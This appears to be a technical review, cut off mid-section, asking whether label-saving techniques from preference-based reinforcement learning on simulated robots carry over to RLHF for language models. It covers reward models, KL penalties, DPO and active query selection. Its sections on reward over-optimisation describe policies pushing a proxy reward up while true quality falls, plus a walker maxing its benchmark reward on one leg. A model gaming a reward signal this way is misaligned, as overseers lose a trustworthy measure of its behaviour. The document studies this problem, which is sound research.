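# Preference-based reinforcement learning for language models: do label savings on control tasks carry over?

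## Learning from comparisons in control and in language models

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a program that scores what the agent does, and adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total score. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. Most people can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, but few could define the difference in terms of a robot's sensor readings. So the trainer shows a person two attempts, asks which is better, and fits a reward function to the answers.

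Preference-based reinforcement learning was developed on video games and simulated robots. Its best-known use today is fine-tuning chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two names overlap in the literature. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the 2017 paper often cited as a founding work of RLHF used the older term. Below, RLHF means only the language-model case.

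Each answered comparison, or label, takes somebody's time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) mentions data budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million, which open research groups cannot afford. Researchers in control have developed many techniques for reaching the same performance with fewer labels. Whether these savings carry over to language models depends partly on how alike the two settings are, which is easiest to see by following one training loop in each.

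### The loop for a simulated walker

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran the loop on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Such tasks are called continuous control because the actions are real-valued motor commands. In the Walker task, a jointed figure has to travel to the right.

Training begins with a randomly initialised policy, so the first movements are aimless. The software cuts out 1.5-second clips (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and shows a contractor two at a time. For Walker, the instructions are to prefer the clip in which the joint where the limbs meet moves to the right or, if the two are roughly equal on that, the clip in which the joint is higher. The contractor picks a clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. A small neural network, the reward model, learns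 to assign each time step a number so that preferred clips have higher totals. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy, using those numbers as rewards. The improved policy produces new clips, some of which go to the contractor, while reward learning and policy training continue.

With 700 human labels per task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a scripted teacher, a program that compares clips by the task's true reward. Human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, and on one task they did better. These ratios are rough because each learning curve for human labels comes from a single run.

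The team removed a rule, standard in several of the tasks, that ends the episode when the robot falls over, because it gives the agent information about the goal without a label. They also found that they had to keep collecting labels during training. When they collected all of them at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, and an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

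"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that 5,000 labels for its video-game experiments cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The paper therefore predicted diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further. Later control algorithms, including PEBBLE, nevertheless continued to reduce it.

### The loop for a chatbot

The standard example for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The starting policy was GPT-3, pretrained on a broad range of internet text and then fine-tuned on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. In each episode, the model writes one response to one prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem because the model's response doesn't affect which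 prompt comes next.

Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 labels, for a total between 200,000 and 1.2 million. These pairs hold less information than the same number of independent pairs, so a count of labels can overstate how informative a dataset is. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, and keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this.

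The last step improved the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, without new human labels. The team could repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but most of their labels compared outputs from the model before reinforcement learning. A similar arrangement failed on Pong. A likely reason it works better here is that training changes a fine-tuned language model's policy much less than it changes a walker's.

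The labels are also noisier than a scripted teacher's. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models for language typically peak at 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and argues that reward is less clearly defined for open-ended writing than for a control task.

RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's later training. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. But developers still need comparisons. Tülu 3, an open recipe that he describes in detail, uses about a million preference pairs.

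### From comparisons to scores

Both reward models rest on the same piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning. For two trajectory segments $A$ and $B$ (the walker's clips), with $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ as the predicted reward for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, it reads

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^B, a_t^B)}.$$

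A response has a single score $r$ instead of a sum. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, the same fraction therefore simplifies to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The walker's loss has the same form, with sums over the clip in place of single scores.

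One label on a walker's clip constrains only the total of 15 to 60 step rewards, so the network has to infer how much each step contributed. A language model's response gets a single score, so the reward model does not have to divide it among steps.

Both formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change their results. For responses, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a label gives no direct information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another.

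In this model, a labeller's mistakes can be informative. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if a labeller always picks the behaviour with the higher reward, the best policy can be impossible to identify. Such answers show which behaviour is better but not by how much, whereas an occasional choice of the worse one shows that the two were close. This is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues' walker learned well from a scripted teacher that always picked the higher reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so for human labellers Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a random answer.

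### Staying close to the starting model

The chatbot's policy does not simply maximise the reward model's score. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the current policy. It is zero when the two models are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training text, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to such text. The penalty also helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The walker's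 objective has no such penalty because its starting policy is random, so there is no reason to stay near it.

The danger that the penalty guards against is reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a simulated labeller, a "gold" reward model that took the place of people. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and a policy then maximised a proxy's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

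$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b \log d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $b$ as fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/b - 1}$, beyond which more training makes the model worse. The KL penalty gave no better trade-off in their runs and acted like stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

They also found that reward models of every size they tried stayed near chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whereas a walker learns its whole task from 700. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the networks differ and the walker's true reward is a simple function of a few positions and speeds. Still, at least with GPT-3-era models, a language reward model may have barely started to learn after a number of comparisons that is ample for a control task.

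More labels helped above that threshold, but Gao and colleagues could not fit their effect as neatly as that of model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes the same gap, so a researcher who claims to have saved labels on a language model has no established curve to measure the saving against.

### Training without a reward model

Many language-model experiments skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution,

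$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

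$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In this original form, direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of labels. It is online when the compared responses come from the model being trained. Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. DPO also lacks the obvious source of uncertainty estimates for rewards, so a technique that uses them to pick comparisons needs a substitute.

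### The two settings side by side

| | Simulated walker (Christiano and colleagues) | Chatbot (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Randomly initialised network | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Length of episode | Many time steps; labellers see clips of 15–60 steps | One prompt, one response |
| Number of tasks or prompts | One task per policy, eight tasks in the benchmark | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for reinforcement learning |
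| Who labels | Contractors, or a scripted teacher | About 40 contractors; a simulated labeller in much research |
| Usual number of labels | 700 human, or 350–1,400 scripted | Roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million correlated pairs; about a million pairs in Tülu 3 |
| How success is measured | The task's true reward | Human preference ratings on held-out prompts |

The starting policy and the number of prompts have opposite effects on how many labels a language model needs. A pretrained model can already write a decent answer, so it has less to learn from labels, but what it learns has to hold across tens of thousands of different requests.

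The difference in the last row affects how far readers can trust a reported saving. A walker's true reward is a fixed number that doesn't depend on labellers' opinions, whereas a chatbot's success is a matter of preference. Researchers commonly measure it by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Lambert and Calandra stress that a higher reward-model score need not mean a better chatbot. A technique could therefore improve the reward model's accuracy for a given number of labels without changing the win rate.

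### Ensemble disagreement and the two kinds of uncertainty

The most widely borrowed idea for saving labels is active selection, which means labelling the comparisons estimated to be most informative instead of choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict the probability that one clip would be preferred, and sent the contractor the pairs with the highest variance across the models' predictions. This variance is called ensemble disagreement. The ensemble's members can be separate reward models or several output heads on one shared network.

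The variance of the members' predictions can distinguish pairs that have the same mean prediction. Suppose two members predict 0.2 and 0.8 for a pair. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.09$. If both members predict 0.5 for another pair, the mean is again 0.5, but the variance is 0.

The two pairs call for different treatment. On the pair with variance 0.09, the members have learned conflicting things, and a label would show which of them is nearer the truth. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as labels arrive. Where both members predict 0.5, labellers probably split evenly on the pair. That uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from the labels themselves, and collecting more of them would only confirm the split.

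A yes-or-no label with mean probability 0.5 has a total variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which splits exactly into predicted label noise and disagreement between members. For the disagreeing members, the noise predicted by each is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the other 0.09 is disagreement. For the agreeing members, the whole 0.25 is predicted noise.

The reliability of this split depends on the ensemble. Two members can both predict 0.5 because neither was trained on anything like the pair, or both predict 0.9 and be wrong. In both cases disagreement is zero even though the ensemble has learned little about the pair. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can keep the number of labels independent of how long the agent trains by requesting them only when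 its candidate reward functions disagree, but their proof depends on assumptions about the labeller and the reward.

The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty also differs between the settings. A scripted teacher that never errs produces no aleatoric uncertainty, so whenever the reward model is unsure, it could still learn something. When labellers agree only 72.6% of the time, many predictions will stay uncertain even with more labels. A selection rule that favours mean probabilities near 0.5 may therefore do little harm on a walker task but waste much of a chatbot's labelling budget on comparisons with no clear winner.

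### Three senses of transfer

A claim that label savings carry over from control to language models can mean any of three things:

- **Transfer of benefit:** the technique beats random selection, or a plain baseline, in both domains.
- **Transfer of ranking:** several methods finish in the same order in both domains.
- **Transfer of size:** the technique saves a similar share of the labels in both domains.

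Suppose, using invented numbers, that random selection needs 700 labels on Walker and 100,000 on a chatbot to reach a given performance. Rule A needs 350 and 95,000, so it saves 50% on Walker and 5% on the chatbot. Rule B needs 560 and 90,000, so it saves 20% on Walker and 10% on the chatbot. The benefit of both rules transfers, since each saves labels on both tasks. Their ranking does not transfer, because A saves more on Walker and B saves more on the chatbot, and neither rule saves the same percentage on both tasks.

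Each claim needs more evidence than the last. Showing a benefit takes one fair comparison with random selection in each domain. Showing that the ranking of methods carries over requires testing the same set of methods in both domains. Establishing the size of the savings requires measuring performance at many label counts and counting labels consistently. Correlated pairs like InstructGPT's make consistent counting difficult. The later sections judge each case by these three senses.

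## How labels were saved on simulated control tasks

Most of the evidence on saving labels in control tasks comes from three papers: Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, PEBBLE, and B-Pref, a benchmark from the same group as PEBBLE. They leave little doubt that good design reduces the number of labels needed. The evidence for active selection is more mixed, as it helped on some tasks but made no difference or did harm on others.

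### Selection by disagreement in 2017

Besides Walker, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven other MuJoCo tasks: Hopper (a one-legged jumper), Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher (an arm that must reach a target) and two tasks in which a cart balances a pendulum. They also trained agents on seven Atari games.

Agents learned each robot task from 700 human labels and each game from 5,500, yet they did less well on the games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but did not match it. With human labels, the Q*bert agent failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

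Two design choices unrelated to selection made a large difference on the robots. The first was showing clips instead of single frames, which took significantly fewer comparisons to reach the same result. The second was training the reward model on comparisons. This worked much better than fitting it to each clip's true total reward, even though totals seem to carry more information. The scale of the rewards probably varies too much for the model to predict exact totals easily.

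The paper isolates the effect of selecting which pairs to label by retraining the agents on randomly chosen pairs, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Each robot curve averages five runs with 700 scripted labels, and each game curve averages three runs with 5,500. The paper reports the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, a count of wins or a significance test. The only conclusion in the text is that selection impairs performance in some tasks.

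Later works describe these curves differently. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) says that selection improved label efficiency in "around three quarters" of the control and Atari tasks, which would be about 11 of the 15. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, calls the same results mixed, with improvement on some tasks and no significant difference, or harm, on others.

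The two descriptions are compatible, but the fraction is less precise than it looks. It pools robot tasks with games, so it doesn't show how many of the eight control tasks benefited. It presumably also depends on judging which noisy curve is higher, when each is based on only three to five runs. Christiano and colleagues never made such a count, and their text neither confirms nor contradicts the fraction. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, went back to random pairs in their 2018 follow-up on Atari.

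Clarke tried to find out why the results were mixed. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, none of four selection rules differed significantly from random choice. Retraining the reward model from scratch after every batch of labels improved performance, but it also did so with random choice. Clarke eventually concluded that the value of selection depends on how many labels a good reward model needs and how often the agent produces informative behaviour. If a few random labels are enough, selection cannot reduce the number needed.

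*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found something similar on a simulated cheetah trained offline, meaning from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. When training started with 50 labels and added ten per round, selecting queries by ensemble disagreement led to a score of 41.6, against 34.2 for random selection. The advantage was smaller when training started with 25 or 100 labels. The paper's explanation is that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough for a good reward model without any selection. If that is right, selection helps only within a certain range of label counts, and a test at one count could easily miss the benefit.

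### How PEBBLE works

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) kept the 2017 reward model almost unchanged and tried to save labels by rebuilding most of the rest of the training loop.

The first change comes before any labelling. Two clips of an untrained robot's aimless movement give a teacher little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore starts with 10,000 steps of unsupervised exploration, in which the agent earns an intrinsic reward (one computed from its own experience) for reaching unfamiliar states:

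$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert.$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $s_t^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has stored. The reward is low when the robot repeats a familiar posture, because the neighbour is close, and higher when the posture is new. By the end of this phase the agent makes varied movements, so the first clips differ in ways a teacher can judge.

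Labelling then begins. The teacher compares a batch of clip pairs, and an ensemble of three small networks learns from the answers. PEBBLE's default selection rule is not ensemble disagreement but entropy. If $P$ is the predicted probability that one clip wins, its entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(P) = -P \log P - (1-P)\log(1-P),$$

which is highest at $P = 0.5$. From a large batch of random pairs, the software sends the teacher those with the highest entropy. Favouring predictions near 0.5 can waste labels on toss-ups, but this hardly matters with a scripted teacher that never errs.

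PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. SAC stores past behaviour in a replay buffer and reuses it, so the policy needs less simulated movement to improve. Lee and colleagues argue that this saves labels too. A likely reason is that PEBBLE collects labels at fixed intervals, so a policy that improves faster produces better behaviour for each labelling session.

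Each step in the buffer is stored with the reward that the reward model gave it at the time, but the reward model keeps changing. Without a correction, the policy would learn from a mixture of current and outdated rewards. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This relabelling takes computing time but requires no input from the teacher. The agent then keeps practising until the next feedback session, and the cycle repeats.

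### Which parts of PEBBLE saved the labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with an error-free scripted teacher on three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and six tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs actions such as opening doors and pressing buttons. The baseline, Preference PPO, is their version of the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO.

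With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well on the locomotion tasks as SAC did with the true reward. Preference PPO received up to 2,100 labels and still fell short of PPO with the true reward. PEBBLE therefore needed at most two-thirds as many labels as Preference PPO to match its true-reward baseline, although the comparison is awkward because the two methods have different baselines. On Meta-World, PEBBLE again matched SAC on all six tasks and beat Preference PPO.

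The evidence for a label saving is the comparison with Preference PPO on the same tasks. The label counts are no lower than in 2017, when training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, but the counts are hard to compare because the tasks and performance ceilings have changed.

The table shows the label budgets and the results Lee and colleagues got when they replaced random choice with an uncertainty-based rule (entropy or ensemble disagreement).

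| Task | Total labels | Labels per session | Uncertainty-based selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 40, 70 or 140 | No extra gain |
| Quadruped | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 20, 35 or 70 | Better |
| Drawer Close, Window Open | 2,500 to 10,000 | 64 | Little difference |
| Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | 64 | Generally better |
| Drawer Open, Sweep Into | 25,000 or 50,000 | 128 | Generally better |

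Selection made little or no difference on the tasks that Lee and colleagues describe as simpler, and it tended to help on the rest. This fits Clarke's suggestion that selection helps most when learning a good reward model takes many labels.

On Quadruped, the two rules that chose pairs by uncertainty both beat random choice. But choosing pairs this way cannot explain much of PEBBLE's lead over Preference PPO, because both methods did it; Preference PPO used ensemble disagreement. Most of the lead must therefore come from exploration, off-policy learning and relabelling.

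The ablations on Quadruped support the same conclusion. With 1,400 labels, relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding unsupervised exploration made the agent learn faster and raised its final performance. Preference PPO also improved on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues gave it the same exploration phase. As in 2017, the reward model learned more from longer clips than from single steps. The paper shows all these effects as learning curves, and it removes relabelling and exploration from PEBBLE only on Quadruped, so we can't use it to work out what percentage of the saving came from each technique.

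The parts of PEBBLE that saved the most labels solve problems of agents that start untrained. A pretrained language model has much less need for a phase designed to make the first comparisons worth showing to a labeler.

Lee and colleagues also labelled some clips themselves, to teach behaviours that had no reward function. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 labels, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. However, the two teams did not score their backflips on a common scale, and both did their own labelling.

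### B-Pref and its imperfect teachers

A teacher that never errs is a poor model of a person, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) built a benchmark around scripted teachers with defined faults. The benchmark covers two locomotion tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and two manipulation tasks (Button Press and Sweep Into). Three of its four authors had also written PEBBLE.

All the teachers are variations on one formula. For clips $A$ and $B$ of $H$ steps, with $r_t$ as the task's true reward at step $t$, the teacher prefers $A$ with probability

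$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is. The teacher answers at random when $\beta = 0$ and, in the limit of infinite $\beta$, always picks the higher total. The discount $\gamma$ gives earlier steps less weight when $\gamma < 1$.

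| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Answers with the probabilities above, at $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips have a low reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Favours the end of the clip, with $\gamma = 0.9$ |

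The Myopic teacher gives later steps much more weight than earlier ones. In a 50-step clip, the first step has a weight of $0.9^{49}$, less than 1% of the weight of the last.

The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold that changes with the agent's progress, because a fixed threshold would not suit every task. The threshold is 10% of the agent's current average return, scaled to the length of a clip. For example, if an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent currently earns 500 per episode, a 50-step clip earns 25 on average, so the Equal teacher declares a tie when the rewards of two clips differ by less than 2.5.

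Lee and colleagues ran ten training runs per setting and divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. To make the comparison fair, they gave both PEBBLE and Preference PPO exploration and disagreement-based selection. PEBBLE did better in most settings. Both algorithms performed fairly well when the answers were correct, but they often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can prefer the worse clip. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the reward model on slightly softened labels, helped only slightly.

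On Quadruped, the agents learned better from Skip and Equal than from Oracle, the error-free teacher used in most control experiments. When Oracle is forced to choose between two nearly identical clips, its choice is correct by the true reward, but it teaches the reward model to separate behaviours that hardly differ.

The team also compared six ways of choosing pairs to label, all with PEBBLE on Quadruped. Three were random choice, entropy and ensemble disagreement. A fourth, coverage, spread the labels over pairs that look different from one another. The other two were hybrids that shortlisted uncertain pairs and then spread the labels among them. Entropy and ensemble disagreement did best. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

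This is the closest control research has to a standard ranking of selection rules, and it comes from one task, Quadruped. In the PEBBLE paper, Quadruped was also the only one of three locomotion tasks on which selection helped. The ranking can therefore guide the choice of rule when selection works, but on Walker the rules may barely differ. The paper that reports the ranking concludes that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

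They also checked how often each rule picked near-ties. With the Equal teacher and 2,000 labels, entropy and ensemble disagreement drew more "equal" answers than the other rules, yet their agents earned higher returns. The Equal teacher reports a tie as a tie, so a single answer is enough to show that the two rewards are close. A labeller who has to pick a winner would answer almost at random, and the reward model would need many such answers to learn the same thing. Uncertainty-based rules could therefore still waste labels on near-ties with that kind of labeller.

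Christiano and colleagues asked for more labels early in training and fewer later. In B-Pref, neither this schedule nor its opposite gave a large gain over spreading the labels evenly.

All three papers compare scores at a given number of labels, but none states how many random labels it would take to match a given number of selected ones. There is therefore no established percentage saving from selection in control to compare with one on language models. Only the first two senses of transfer, benefit and ranking, have much of a control result for comparison.

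### What has changed since

Control researchers have proposed many algorithms since 2021, including SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and QPA, but they have changed their test conditions much less. For example, *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy labels, takes its Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers from B-Pref.

*SENIOR* (2025) combines a new selection rule with an exploration method. Its simulated experiments use six Meta-World tasks, which all involve opening, closing, locking or unlocking a door or window, or pressing a handle. A scripted teacher supplies the labels, and PEBBLE is still one of the baselines. Unlike most others, the paper also includes four tasks on a physical robot.

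*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses Walker, Quadruped and four state-based Meta-World tasks, two of which, Button Press and Sweep Into, are also in B-Pref. It also includes two tasks in which the agent sees images. The main experiments again use a scripted teacher, but others test the method with noisy labels and real people. The method saves labels by using prior knowledge. The agent starts with a rough reward function, for instance one learned from 50 demonstrations, and uses the labels to correct it.

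Another recent approach adds information to each label. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), each label comes with a reason for the preference, and the learned reward transfers better to a new task without further labels. The training data consist of 2,000 labelled pairs for each of three Meta-World tasks, and the preferences follow the environment's own reward. Giving a reason would take a person more effort than clicking, so a fair count of savings would have to allow for that.

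Comparing scores from 2021 and 2026 does not reliably show how far the field has progressed, because tasks with the same name may differ. *PAWS* (2026) uses ten Meta-World tasks but randomises the goals and starting positions and hides part of the robot's recent history from the policy. Under these conditions, DPPO, an older method, succeeds at most 35% of the time on any task.

These papers do not change the overall conclusions from 2021. Several save labels by using another source of information, such as demonstrations or reasons, and labels still usually come from the scripted teacher.

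### What a scripted teacher leaves out

A scripted teacher makes experiments fast, repeatable and cheap. The experimenter also knows the true reward and can therefore measure success exactly. But the same reward function provides both the labels and the final score, so an agent can score full marks even if nobody who saw its behaviour would endorse that function.

In the PEBBLE experiments, a walker trained on the benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues got it to use both legs with 200 labels from a person. A scripted teacher could not have made this correction, because its labels come from the same reward, which already gave the one-legged walk the maximum score.

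The program also has more information than a person does. It adds up the exact reward at every step, so the oracle version can rank two clips that look identical on a screen. Some benchmark rewards include terms that no viewer could see, such as the penalties for large motor forces that Christiano and colleagues had to remove from their tasks for this reason. This precision matters especially for active selection, because uncertainty-based rules select close pairs. However, selection still helped on Quadruped when the Equal teacher in B-Pref labeled near-ties as ties, which partly answers this objection.

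The simulated teachers' errors are also simpler than human ones. B-Pref adds only one fault at a time, and its Mistake teacher flips 10% of its answers regardless of how hard the pair is. Two such teachers making independent mistakes would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6%, which would take an error rate of about 16% each. That estimate is valid only if each pair has one right answer and all disagreement is error. People who compare chatbot responses may want different things, and no setting of the B-Pref formula represents a group of labellers with different rewards.

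Meta-World budgets of up to 50,000 labels are practical only because a program answers each comparison instantly. Christiano and colleagues found that people took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to provide 50,000 labels to train one agent on one task. Some "label-efficient" results would therefore still take far more human time than a lab would ask of its staff.

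Scripted labels do not always make a method look better than human labels would. *SENIOR* describes its scripted teacher as setting an upper limit on performance, but the 2017 results include exceptions. Human labels beat scripted ones on Ant because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that stood upright, and this guided learning better than the benchmark's own bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent past a stage where random exploration rarely succeeds.

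A recent comparison suggests that the average gap between scripted and human labels can be small. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its method with both kinds of label on seven datasets of recorded behaviour, and the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. The whole drop comes from the two Walker datasets, where the average fell from 87.2 to 75.1. On the other five, human labels did about as well as scripted ones. The averages are somewhat uncertain because two of the manipulation tasks have identical scripted scores and margins of error, which may be a copying mistake.

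That experiment changes who gives the labels but not how the pairs are chosen. Christiano and colleagues, Clarke, and the PEBBLE and B-Pref teams all used scripted labels when they compared selected pairs with random ones. A program takes no longer to label a close pair than an easy one. A person may take longer over a close pair, get it wrong or click "can't tell", and these experiments measured none of those effects with real labellers.

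## Choosing which summaries to compare when training a reward model

The control experiments tested active selection with labels from a program. The first test on a language model seems to be Gleave and Irving's in 2022, which used labels from people. They chose which pairs of summaries to label by ensemble disagreement, the rule that Christiano and colleagues had tried on robots and video games with mixed results. It did no better than picking pairs at random. Two years later, a group at Oxford clearly reduced the number of labels needed on the same dataset, but only after adding a second component to the rule.

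### The 2022 trial

Gleave and Irving used existing labels from a public 2020 dataset, for which Stiennon and colleagues had asked people to compare pairs of machine-written summaries. Most of these were summaries of Reddit posts from a collection called TL;DR, with 92,858 labels for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 labels, for summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM), served as a test on unfamiliar text.

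Summaries take far longer to judge than clips of a walking robot. Gleave and Irving assumed five minutes per comparison. At that rate, 100,000 labels would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so a selection rule that saved even a tenth of the labels would be worth having.

Their reward model had 417 million parameters, which was small even then. To build an ensemble, they copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned all of the copy's weights on a different random half of the labels.

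For every label, the software drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set, picked one of them by a fixed rule and revealed the human answer. It did this 4,096 times. The team compared four rules:

- **Random** picks any of the 16.
- **Uncertainty** picks the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- **Variance** picks the pair with the highest ensemble disagreement, much as Christiano and colleagues did.
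- **Thompson** picks one ensemble member at random, then the pair to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of the other three significantly beat Random over five training seeds. This held after both 1,024 and 4,096 labels, and on both news articles and Reddit posts.

Five runs could easily have missed a modest saving, though. Even with all 92,858 labels, the 417M model agreed with people on only 61.8% (±3 points) of the test pairs, about 12 points better than guessing. A rule that saved a fifth of 4,096 labels might therefore have moved the learning curve by less than the width of its error bars. Gao and colleagues later found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were near chance, and 4,096 is only about twice that.

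### Checking the uncertainty estimates against an oracle

Gleave and Irving explained the Uncertainty rule's failure by label noise, which varies a lot between pairs of summaries and is often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. The rule therefore probably used many of its labels on pairs with no clear preference. The Variance rule should have avoided this problem, yet it did no better.

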